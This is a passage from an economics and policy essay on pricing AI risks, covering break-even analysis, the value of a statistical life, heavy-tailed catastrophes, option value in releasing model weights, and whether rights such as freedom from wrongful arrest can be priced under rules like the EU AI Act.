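Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because a measure is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This is a good reply when the measure is cheap and clearly useful. Several of their examples are pandemic measures, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, and stricter laboratory safety procedures. Engineers know roughly what these measures cost and how they would help. For AI, Shulman and Thornley call for more work on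 making systems reliably follow human intentions, and for slower, better-tested releases. Nobody knows how much a billion dollars of such work would reduce the risk, so the argument is stronger for vaccines than for AI research.

### What would have to be true

A decision-maker who distrusts every estimate of the probability of a disaster can calculate how high it would have to be for a measure to just pay for itself, then judge whether the real probability is plausibly higher. This is a break-even calculation, like the break-even VSL for the self-driving cars' sensors. An October 2025 RAND report takes this approach to AI risk, exploring what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response measures to be worth their cost.

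Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million a life, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%. The $31 billion package costs $91 a person, so it breaks even if it cuts the risk by only about 1 in 110,000. People who disagree about whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10% might still agree that good security at the leading AI companies would reduce it by at least that much.

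The method works for smaller disasters too. Suppose a programme costing $10 billion a year would halve the annual chance of an AI disaster that would cause $2 trillion in damage. The programme breaks even if that chance is 1% without it, because half of 1% of $2 trillion is $10 billion. If the same safeguards also prevented $6 billion in damage from ordinary accidents each year, the reduction in disaster risk would only need to be worth $4 billion, and the programme would break even at a chance of 0.4%.

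Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI agents working inside complex systems will cause frequent accidents even if everyone takes precautions. In earlier work, he and David Frelinger drew analogies with past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. None would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could together cost a great deal. Safeguards against everyday failures are therefore easier to justify than research that matters only if AI threatens everyone, because part of their benefit doesn't depend on the disputed probability of that threat.

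A break-even figure still leaves readers with the hardest judgement, which is whether extinction is more likely than the threshold. This is easier than estimating the probability itself when the threshold is far from most people's estimates, but not when it falls among them. The figure also depends on how much the measure is assumed to reduce the risk. If the $10 billion programme cut the chance of disaster by a twentieth instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 10% a year.

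Safety spending can pass a cost-benefit test and still go unfunded. Jones described the AI companies' situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that it may be safer than its rivals and that slowing down alone would change little. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research. The tax would make the companies that create the risk pay part of the cost, but a careful developer would pay the same tax as a careless one that bought the same number of chips.

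The same prices can also be used to argue for taking the risk. In an earlier paper, published in 2024, Jones asked what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, since people would be trading one danger of death against another. His model of safety spending leaves this choice out because it assumes companies will develop AI in any case.

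### A price for everyone

A few works put a total price on human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which deals with AI that escapes human control, gives a price of about $543.5 trillion. It bases this on total world wealth and a value of $50,000 per life from Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a 2004 book on catastrophes. Such prices differ mainly because they use different values per life, as the table shows for a world of 8 billion people.

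| Value per life | Used by | Price of 8 billion lives | Value of cutting the risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Posner | $400 trillion | $400 million |
| $2.7 million | OECD, world average | $21,600 trillion | $21.6 billion |
| $10 million | Jones | $80,000 trillion | $80 billion |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | $113,600 trillion | $113.6 billion |

Valuing a life at $10 million instead of $50,000 makes the total 200 times as large, which can decide whether a safeguard goes ahead. A safeguard that cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would cost far more than it was worth at Posner's value of $50,000, but would be worth the money at any of the other values.

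The evidence from wages and purchases does not support Posner's value of $50,000 per life. At that value, a person would pay only $5 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, whereas US workers appear to demand around $1,000 to accept one. Even Thaler and Rosen's estimate of $176,000, in the far more valuable dollars of 1967, was more than three times as high. The OECD's world average, which allows for lower incomes, is still 54 times Posner's value. Adding the world's wealth to the total does not make up the difference, because at $10 million a life, the value of all the property on Earth would be negligible compared with that of the lives.

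The larger totals look absurd for a different reason: $80,000 trillion is far more than everyone together could pay, although nobody has to pay it. Multiplying a VSL by the world's population is useful only for pricing small changes in risk, like the one-in-a-million cut in the table. Whether the method still works when each person's own risk is as large as 1% is a separate problem.

### Foreigners and future people

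The results of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley include only American lives, though extinction would kill everyone. For Americans, cutting the risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion. For the other 7.9 billion people, it is worth about $21 trillion more, using the OECD's world average for the value of a statistical life. The results therefore leave out most of the benefit.

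One answer is that leaving out benefits to other countries makes the test stricter. A measure that is worth its cost to Americans alone will also be worth it to the world, and a government can defend it to its own voters without asking them to pay for anyone else's safety. This argument works for a country as large as the United States, but the same cut in risk would be worth only $60 billion to a country of 6 million people with the same VSL. If it cost $100 billion, no such country would pay for it alone, even though two of them together should. National cost-benefit analysis will therefore reject some measures that are worth far more to the world than they cost, unless governments share the cost.

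A deeper disagreement is whether extinction harms the people who would otherwise have been born. If harm means being worse off than one would otherwise be, it is hard to see how extinction harms people who never exist. On the opposite view, their loss is the worst thing about extinction, because there could be so many of them. Jones allows for either view by adding a term for future generations to the value of life. His cautious version assumes that the future contains only as many people as are alive today, and that each newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raised the average across his simulations from 8.1% of GDP to 18.4%.

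The value of future lives dominates these estimates when the assumed future population is large. If a trillion future people are valued at $10 million each, the same as people alive now, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 trillion, about a third of US GDP, compared with $80 billion if only the present population counts. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would require governments to impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

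In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that people who care about the distant future should support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, and that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on concern for future generations. They add that these people could still persuade others to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which civilization could recover, and that governments should fund these to the extent that living people are willing to pay.

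Their case holds for cheap measures, which pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations are not counted. It is weaker for spending on the scale Jones considers. In his baseline, once the units are made consistent, a 1% risk justifies no spending if only living Americans count, and about 4.9% of GDP a year if one future generation counts as well. To choose between those results, a government would have to decide how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. The VSL is no basis for that decision, because it is estimated from what living people pay for their own safety.

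## Where expected cost fails: extreme and irreversible losses

The estimates for AI catastrophe apply the VSL to risks of death of about 1%, which are much larger than the job risks used to calculate it. At $10 million a life, a 50% risk of death would have a price of $5 million. Few people could pay that much to avoid the risk, and many would not accept it for any sum.

### When the risk is large

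The least that people would accept for bearing a risk of death rises faster than the risk does. According to *How to value a person's life*, this is because money may be worthless to someone who dies, so each dollar of compensation is worth less as the chance of living to spend it falls.

A formula from Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, can show how quickly willingness to accept outgrows willingness to pay. In a simple version, a person's satisfaction is 1/D − 1/c while they are alive and zero if they die, where c is consumption and D is the level of consumption at which they starve to death. The table applies this to someone who consumes $100,000 a year, has a VSL of $10 million, and has to pay or spend the money within the year.

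| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay | Least the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $990 | $1,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,100 | $11,100 |
| 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $33,300 | $101,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $50,000 | No sum is enough |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $98,000 | No sum is enough |

For the smallest risk, the VSL is accurate to within about 1%. At a risk of 1 in 100, it gives twice what the person would pay to avoid the risk, and no payment would persuade the person to take it. In this formula, extra money can raise satisfaction by at most 1%, which cannot make up for a 1% chance of losing everything. A different formula would put the limit elsewhere, and real people can save money or leave it to their children. But the gap between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to take it always widens as the risk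 grows, so the choice between the two measures matters far more for catastrophes than for car accidents. The people in this example would each pay AI developers $50,000 to remove a 1% risk of extinction, but no payment from developers would persuade them to permit it.

### Before and after the victims are known

Economists usually avoid having to price large individual risks by valuing a project before anyone knows whom it will kill. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. He was discussing a common test that counts a project as good if those who gain can fully compensate those who lose. Nobody can compensate a person for immediate death, so a project that is certain to kill someone always fails it. E. J. Mishan had proposed paying everyone for a small extra risk instead, which costs a finite amount. Broome answered that someone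 will still die uncompensated, and that the government knows this when it approves the project.

In one of his cases, a sealed box contains a computer's list of the people a project will kill. If officials open the box, the people named will not accept any sum, and the project is rejected. If they leave it shut, everyone accepts a modest payment and the project goes ahead, although the same people die. Under this method, a project that kills a thousand unknown people would also rank above one that kills a single known person.

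AI could make such cases common. For example, a diagnostic system might miss a fatal disease in patients with a rare gene, at a hospital group that holds every patient's genome. Before anyone searches the records, a million patients might each accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. A search would identify the one patient who would die, and she would not accept even the combined $10 million in exchange for her life.

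Broome thought money was a poor measure of death, but he did not conclude that life has infinite value or that every project that kills is wrong. He compared money to roses. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, but that would only mean that roses are a poor measure of large losses, not that a dry day is infinitely valuable.

One reply is that people can have good reason to accept a rule before they know whom it will hurt. All million patients might prefer a better diagnostic service with a tiny risk, and forbidding it would deny them all what they want. Gould and Thaler find that society's preferences can conflict before and after it learns who will be sick, even if it knows the number of patients in advance. It isn't obvious that the later preference should take priority. Another reply is to measure what the victim would pay to avoid the harm, which is finite because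 she can offer only what she has. But this makes a rich victim's life count for more than a poor one's.

The argument from prior agreement is the stronger reply, but it works only if nobody can find out who the victims are. A regulator can reasonably use the VSL to set a general standard for diagnostic systems. The hospital group can't use the VSL to justify not searching its records, because a search would let the group warn the patient.

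### When expected loss has no limit

Expected loss is a sum over possible outcomes, and that sum may not be finite when the losses have a heavy tail. With a bell curve, according to Conte and Kelly (2021), only 0.13% of outcomes lie more than three standard deviations above the average, and the probability of larger ones quickly becomes negligible. With a heavy tail, the probabilities fall so slowly that the rarest disasters can account for most of the expected loss.

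Suppose each disaster in a series is half as likely as the one before and leaves the world with half as much consumption. Suppose also that satisfaction is −1/c, where c is consumption and its normal level is 1, so that a given loss reduces satisfaction more when people have less.

| Consumption left | Loss of satisfaction | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.0100 |
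| 1/4 | 3 | 1 in 200 | 0.0150 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 1 in 400 | 0.0175 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 1 in 800 | 0.0188 |

Every further row adds almost 0.02, so the total grows without limit. If each disaster were a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would settle at about 0.027.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives a reason to expect the first kind of tail. Analysts have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, uncertainty about its width makes extreme outcomes more likely in the analysts' estimate, which gives it a heavy tail. More data helps, but no finite amount removes the problem, because disasters are rare. If people are also strongly averse to ruin, and nothing known in advance limits the damage, the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption has no upper bound.

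A ceiling on losses makes the answer finite but not reliable. The total is 0.12 if the disasters in the table stop when just under 1% of consumption is left, 0.18 if they stop at just under 0.1%, and 0.38 if they stop at a millionth. Weitzman sets his own ceiling by giving civilization something like a VSL. If its survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody has evidence that could settle which multiple is right.

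Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The risk aversion it assumes implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Given the tail he found, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, compared with 2 in the table and in Weitzman's example. But those countries had neighbours that could still trade with them and send aid, so we can learn little from their history about a disaster that strikes everyone.

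His more useful point is that a decision depends only on losses that a policy can change. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. He illustrates a practical test with building codes. Planners first work out how far houses should be from a fault line, considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They then repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, planners can ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, they cannot use expected loss to identify a best policy. An AI regulator could run the same test on a proposed safeguard by adding rarer and larger disasters.

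If only living people count, extinction is the largest possible loss from AI. The $80,000 trillion price for everyone alive could set that upper limit, but it applies the VSL to certain death. The list of possible disasters is also incomplete, as Carpenter and colleagues warn. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so the decision to use it has to rest on tests like the one for earthquakes.

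### Several catastrophes at once

Even when every loss is finite, a government cannot value the prevention of AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars separately and then add the results. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example with two catastrophes, each of which is certain to halve consumption at the same future date unless society prevents it. Preventing either one means giving up a fixed share of consumption both today and at that date.

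With satisfaction again equal to −1/c, society would give up at most 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if the other still happened. To prevent both, it would give up at most 60%, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures. Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each programme passes its own cost-benefit test, because 35% is less than 40%, but society should choose only one.

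| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100% | 25% | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65% | 32.5% | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 42% | 42% | −4.73 |

Paying for the first programme leaves society poorer, so a further sacrifice would hurt more. The second programme is then worth only a third of what remains, which is less than its cost.

The other catastrophe also has the opposite effect of making prevention more valuable. If only one of the two threatened society, preventing it would be worth 33% instead of 40%. A second, unprevented danger makes people poorer in future, when another loss would hurt them more. A study that considers AI alone can therefore undervalue preventing an AI catastrophe if other dangers go unaddressed, or overvalue it if society is already paying heavily to prevent them.

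Many small programmes can cause the same problem as two large ones. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of dangers. Preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, but society should prevent only 17 of them if its risk-aversion coefficient is 2, and only six if it is 4.

Their model is a limited guide to AI because the catastrophes in these examples reduce consumption rather than kill people, and the costs last forever. If damage and costs both reduced the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, the ordinary rule would work again. The correction is also negligible for a few cheap safeguards, but it matters for spending on the scale of Jones's estimates, which would compete with other large programmes for the same income.

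### The value of waiting

Expected cost can also mislead when an action is irreversible and better information is coming. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in 1974 for the development of natural areas. An area left wild can still be built on later, but building on it may destroy it permanently. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

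A developer faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Once others have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. Suppose publication would bring $10 billion of benefits in each of two years, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $70 billion of harm in the second year. By the end of the first year, tests will show whether it is dangerous.

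| Choice | Model is safe (80%) | Model is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $20 billion | −$50 billion | $6 billion |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | $10 billion | $0 | $8 billion |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing would approve publication, because publishing now is worth $6 billion and never publishing is worth nothing. Waiting is worth $2 billion more than publishing now. On these figures, the analyst would reject immediate publication only if the chance of danger were above 29%, but waiting is better than publishing now whenever that chance is above 17%.

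The expected-value arithmetic is correct, but the analyst left out the option of waiting. Waiting is better only if the release cannot be reversed and the tests could reveal a danger. If the developer could withdraw the model as soon as the tests found a danger, releasing it now would be worth $18 billion. This favours offering a new model through the developer's own servers, where it can be withdrawn, before publishing its weights. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only lose a year of benefits.

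Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom the model would have helped doctors save during the first year. Weitzman describes the same dilemma in climate policy, where society may later regret either its accumulated emissions or huge investments in clean technology that proved unnecessary.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely. If it comes, some industries will be unable to switch back.

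In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrived, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous industries and add others as the estimated chance of disaster falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

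A better technology should spread more slowly because its power to do damage grows along with its usefulness, while most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay sacrifices little of their value. This result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax to correct this, charging each industry for the expected harm to others. In the slower-growth example, an industry whose potential harm to others was twice its output would owe about 71% of its output at first and about 30% after 20 years without a disaster. But a single tax rate for every industry can fail, because the most harmful uses may do little damage to the companies that profit from them, as with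 disinformation on social media. Regulators can then do better by barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

The long delays are illustrative. The model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is particularly doubtful for AI. If people learn mainly from use, delaying adoption also delays the knowledge that would make it safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trials in a few industries might then be worthwhile.

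### Rules that rely less on expected loss

A regulator could instead cap the probability of ruin, for example by banning any AI system with more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of causing extinction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites work by Tonn, who concluded that our obligations to future generations make only extremely small extinction risks acceptable. Regulators could set a cap without pricing extinction, but they would still have to estimate its probability, the number experts dispute most. The cap would also have to cover all systems together, since a hundred systems that each just met the limit would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

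A cap on risk costs society the benefits of the systems it forbids. Consider a system with a risk of 2 in 100,000 a year, which amounts to 160,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. If the system would bring $50 billion of benefits a year, banning it costs about $310,000 per expected death prevented, well below any official VSL. If it would bring $5 trillion, the ban costs about $31 million per death, more than twice the US Department of Transportation's figure. The cap forbids the system in both cases. People who give great weight to future generations may accept that, but others will think the cap should take the size of the benefits into account.

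Under a worst-case rule, the best option is the one whose worst outcome is least bad, so the rule needs no probabilities. In the model-weights example, it would rule out immediate publication even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. It also would not distinguish between waiting and never publishing, since the worst result of each is zero. Nordhaus's asteroid example shows how expensive such a rule can be. With AI, the rule may also give no guidance, because every option can have a terrible worst case. A powerful model might help someone create a pandemic, but stopping its development might leave the world without a vaccine for a natural one.

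A narrower approach would use cost-benefit analysis for ordinary accidents and precaution only for catastrophes. Regulators would require safeguards or a delay wherever there was a plausible route to catastrophe, even if nobody could estimate its probability well. Kemp and colleagues argue that expected-value analysis is insufficient for catastrophic climate risks. Shulman and Thornley would instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes too.

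The objection to this precautionary rule is that almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster. Weitzman himself asked whether a precautionary principle based on his theorem would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and he had no full answer. Limiting the rule to "plausible" routes to disaster helps, but nobody has stated how probable a route must be to count as plausible. If the rule blocked a system that would have been safe, everyone who would have benefited from that system would lose out.

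Of the three rules, precaution limited to catastrophe is probably the best suited to AI, provided that it also limits the cost of precautions and requires regulators to review them as evidence arrives. Delay is easiest to justify when it is short, useful tests are under way and the potential loss is irreversible. If two safeguards would block the same route to catastrophe equally well, a regulator can still compare their costs in dollars and choose the cheaper one without putting a price on extinction.

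## Harms said to have no price: rights, dignity and democracy

Many AI rules involve a direct trade-off between money and a right, so a regulator cannot avoid the question of price just by choosing the cheaper of two equally good safeguards. People often say that a right has no price, but they may mean different things, and only some of these meanings would stop a regulator from using monetary values.

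Saying that liberty has no price can mean that liberty and money are incommensurable, which means they share no common scale. Gardbaum points out in *Law, incommensurability, and expression* that one option may still be better or worse than another without such a scale. A year in prison because of an AI system's mistake is plainly worse than a wrong $10 parking fine, even if nobody can say how many times worse.

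A stronger claim is that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. If this is true of a right and a sum of money, they cannot even be ranked.

A loss is incompensable if no payment would make up for it. Death is the clearest case, but incompensable losses can still be compared, since two deaths are worse than one. Regret is a poor guide to whether a loss is incompensable. The philosopher James Griffin noted that what we give up is often irreplaceable even when the choice was easy. Someone who much prefers vanilla ice cream may still miss the chocolate they turned down. Whether money can make up for a harm also affects what damages are for. Radin (1993) contrasts a "commodified" conception of compensation, which puts harm and dollars on the same scale, with a noncommodified one that does not. On the noncommodified view, a court that awards $1 million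 for a child's death has not calculated what the child was worth.

Others who say a right has no price mean that any violation of it outweighs any amount of money, which Griffin calls trumping. This ranking is clear but hard to follow in practice. Every method of policing sometimes leads to the arrest of an innocent person, so a city that applied it strictly would have to stop arresting people.

### Ten wrongful arrests and a small improvement

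Suppose a city is considering face recognition software that would identify people who use stolen bank cards. Each year the software would prevent $5 million of fraud and lead the police to arrest ten innocent people. After long debate, the city council finds that using the software would be neither better nor worse than not using it.

The two options are not equally good. If they were, any improvement to the system would make it the better choice. Suppose an upgrade prevented another $50,000 of fraud and changed nothing else. The system would be better than before, but few council members who were torn between the options would now consider the matter settled.

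Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's version, in which someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career does not settle the choice. A fixed price would settle every such case. At exactly $500,000 per wrongful arrest, having the system and not having it would be equally good, so the upgrade would decide the matter. At any other price, one option would already have been better before the upgrade.

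Perhaps one option is better and the council doesn't know enough to tell which. Raz thought instead that some options are truly incomparable, and that refusing to compare them can be part of valuing them properly. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, much as people in the experiments on taboo trade-offs objected to weighing a child's life against a hospital budget. Raz did not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who chose the money was acting against reason. He thought that a person who treats the two as exchangeable has chosen a life that may be fulfilling in other ways but leaves them incapable of real companionship. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in. Raz's account also fits private life better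 than government, because individuals can choose what kind of life to lead, while the council is choosing for people who may be arrested.

Chang thinks the small-improvement argument leaves out a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. Still, Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. If we imagine a series of slightly better sculptors leading up to Michelangelo, no single step seems large enough to make the comparison with Mozart impossible. The council could reason in the same way that a system that prevented only $10,000 of fraud and caused ten wrongful arrests would clearly be worse than no system, and that raising the amount of fraud prevented a little at a time should not suddenly make the two options incomparable.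 The argument is not conclusive, because it resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap although removing all of them does.

John Broome, who devised the sealed-box example, attributes these cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the face recognition system is better than having none. Broome supported this view with a general principle about comparisons, but other philosophers have found counterexamples to it. His explanation is still the simplest of the three, since everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague. Its weakness is that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by declaring the man bald, but if the council declared the system better, people would still want to know whether it was.

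The council can still act under any of these views. According to the economist Amartya Sen, a justified choice only has to be no worse than the alternatives. But a series of such choices can lead to a bad result. Having rejected the system that prevents $5 million of fraud, the council might a year later accept one that prevents $4 million and causes the same number of wrongful arrests, ten. Each decision looks defensible on its own, but the city ends up with a worse system than the one it turned down. Rejecting the first system was a mistake if a wrongful arrest costs less than $500,000, and accepting the second was a mistake if it costs more than $400,000, so the council made at least one mistake whatever the price.

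Broome would allow the council to change its mind if it disowned its earlier decision. Chang thinks that people who face options on a par can commit to one and so gain a reason to stick to it. A council could make such a commitment by publishing its reasons for the first decision and applying them to the second. It can therefore get some of the consistency a price provides without setting a price.

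### The case against pricing

Many critics of pricing think that money is the wrong way to value certain goods, even if a comparison is possible. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects cost-benefit analysis in both ethics and social life, according to the Diversity Reading List's entry on her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics*. She argues that comparing the overall worth of two goods is often pointless. Ranking every work of art would be foolish and boring, and on a free Sunday afternoon it makes sense to follow a whim. Her most important example is a person who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. In ordinary moral thinking, she says, we consider what the person owes to each, not whether a mother is worth more than a friend. Similarly, the council might ask what the police owe someone before arresting them, such as a reasonable suspicion based on evidence.

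Chang replies that we sometimes have to compare goods of this kind, even if it is unpleasant, and that two things can be comparable without there being a single property that both have in some amount. This counters the claim that comparison is impossible, but it doesn't show that the council can skip the question of what it owes the people it arrests.

Cass Sunstein, who worked on the jury study, argued in 1994 that measuring different goods on a single scale can conflict with how people, on reflection, understand those goods. Recording a wrongful arrest as a $500,000 loss, for example, treats it as the same kind of loss as a wrecked police car. Sunstein later became a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, which suggests that people can accept this point and still find prices useful.

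Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, attack the use of cost-benefit analysis in environmental policy. They argue that if life is beyond price, so is a small risk to it, because a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. This proves too much, since people who consider their lives priceless still cross busy roads to buy a newspaper. Their other objections are stronger:

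- People want different things as citizens and as consumers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness area but would go skiing there if someone built it. Their spending would misrepresent their views.
- Equal risks can deserve unequal responses. A day of skiing, a day of construction work and 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old US legal limit each carry a risk of death of a little under one in a million. Nobody consented to the arsenic, so the government has most reason to act on that.
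- Analysts often lack the time and money to find the right price. In its study of arsenic, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a value for chronic bronchitis to price non-fatal bladder cancer.

The last problem is likely to be worse for AI, where analysts have few prices to borrow. An official who needs a figure for a wrongful arrest might take one from a data leak settlement simply because that figure is available.

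Heinzerling and Ackerman also object that adding up dollar benefits leaves out fairness. Eight of the ten people arrested might come from one poor neighbourhood, while banks and shops would get most of the gain from preventing fraud.

Harm to democracy is even harder to price. Suppose an AI voice service phones 10,000 people with the wrong election date, and they all miss the vote. If each would have paid $20 to be able to vote, the harm is priced at $200,000. That estimate would be the same whether the calls were spread across a country or aimed at one district where 2,000 votes decided the result. Willingness to pay also gives a rich voter's loss more weight than a poor voter's, although elections are meant to count their votes equally.

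### What a refusal to price leaves unsaid

Defenders of pricing reply that officials who must state their assumptions in public find it harder to favour their friends or hide a bad decision. They also argue that governments that don't put prices on harms waste money that could save lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman describe a well-known list of safety measures whose cost per year of life saved ran from nothing to $99 billion. A study based on it concluded that the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by paying for the cheapest measures first. Heinzerling and Ackerman point out that the government had never proposed the pollution controls in the part of the list they reproduce, including the $99 billion one. That makes the list poor evidence of actual waste, but it does not refute the argument that a fixed budget saves more lives when officials compare costs.

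The law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner offer a more modest defence. They treat cost-benefit analysis as a practical procedure for officials, not a definition of what is right. It gives a rough guide to people's overall well-being, which matters alongside rights and fairness. Officials have to choose in any case, and if they refuse to name a price, they still make a trade-off but don't disclose what it was.

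By rejecting the face recognition system, the council acts as though avoiding a wrongful arrest is worth at least $500,000. If it then refuses to spend $200,000 on police training that would prevent four wrongful arrests, it acts as though avoiding one is worth less than $50,000. These decisions conflict, but both may have sounded principled at the time, and the conflict is hard to notice without dividing the money by the number of arrests.

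A price is much less useful for deciding what the city may do to people. Suppose the council sets the price at $300,000 and pays that sum to everyone the police wrongly arrest because of the system. Its accounts now show a gain of $2 million a year and no sign of a problem. But the people arrested never agreed to sell their liberty, and paying them afterwards does not mean they consented.

The council could instead list the arrests separately and see what it can decide without pricing them. A rule could require the police to find independent evidence before arresting anyone the software identifies. Wrongful arrests would fall from ten to two, but the system would prevent $400,000 less fraud and the extra police work would cost $300,000. The rule would therefore cost $87,500 for each wrongful arrest it prevents. Council members who would pay anything from $100,000 to $2 million to prevent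 one can all support it. With the rule in place, the system would bring in a net $4.3 million for two wrongful arrests, or $2.15 million each, so the same members can support the system too.

Adler and Posner's side is right that the arithmetic helps, and in this case it works without an agreed price. But neither the arithmetic nor a higher price per arrest would satisfy a council member who thinks the police should not scan the faces of innocent shoppers at all, or one who objects that both wrongful arrests are likely to happen in the same neighbourhood.

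### Rights as risks in the EU's AI Act

The final AI Act, like the proposal before it, treats risk as something officials could calculate by combining the probability of harm with its severity. But the harms it covers include damage to democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights such as dignity, free expression and a fair trial. The European Commission said in its 2021 impact assessment that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

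Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, try to reconcile the two. They treat the Act as sorting AI systems into three main levels: prohibited systems, high-risk systems that must meet detailed requirements, and the rest, which it leaves largely unregulated. Yet they found no method for calculating risk in either the 2021 assessment or the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

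Gasiola and colleagues accept that euros are a suitable measure of severity for only some rights. Money suits the right to property or the freedom to run a business, but not free expression or the rule of law. Courts sometimes award money for a violation, as with the €400 award over an internet address, and they routinely judge how serious an interference with a right is when deciding whether it was proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking violations by severity on an ordinal scale, which requires no price.

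The next problem is how to combine severity with probability. Suppose officials score severity from 0 to 100. An AI system that helps border police decide whom to detain has a 1% chance a year of causing a grave violation, which scores 90. Another system, which sorts job advertisements, has a 60% chance of causing a minor one, which scores 5.

Expected risk, calculated like expected loss, is 0.9 for the border system and 3 for the job advertisements. Officials who regulate everything above 2 will regulate the job advertisements and ignore the border system. Gasiola and colleagues regard this as a blind spot, because a very severe harm can count as a minimal risk if it is unlikely enough. Multiplying is also valid only if a score of 90 is exactly 18 times as bad as a score of 5, which a ranking alone cannot establish.

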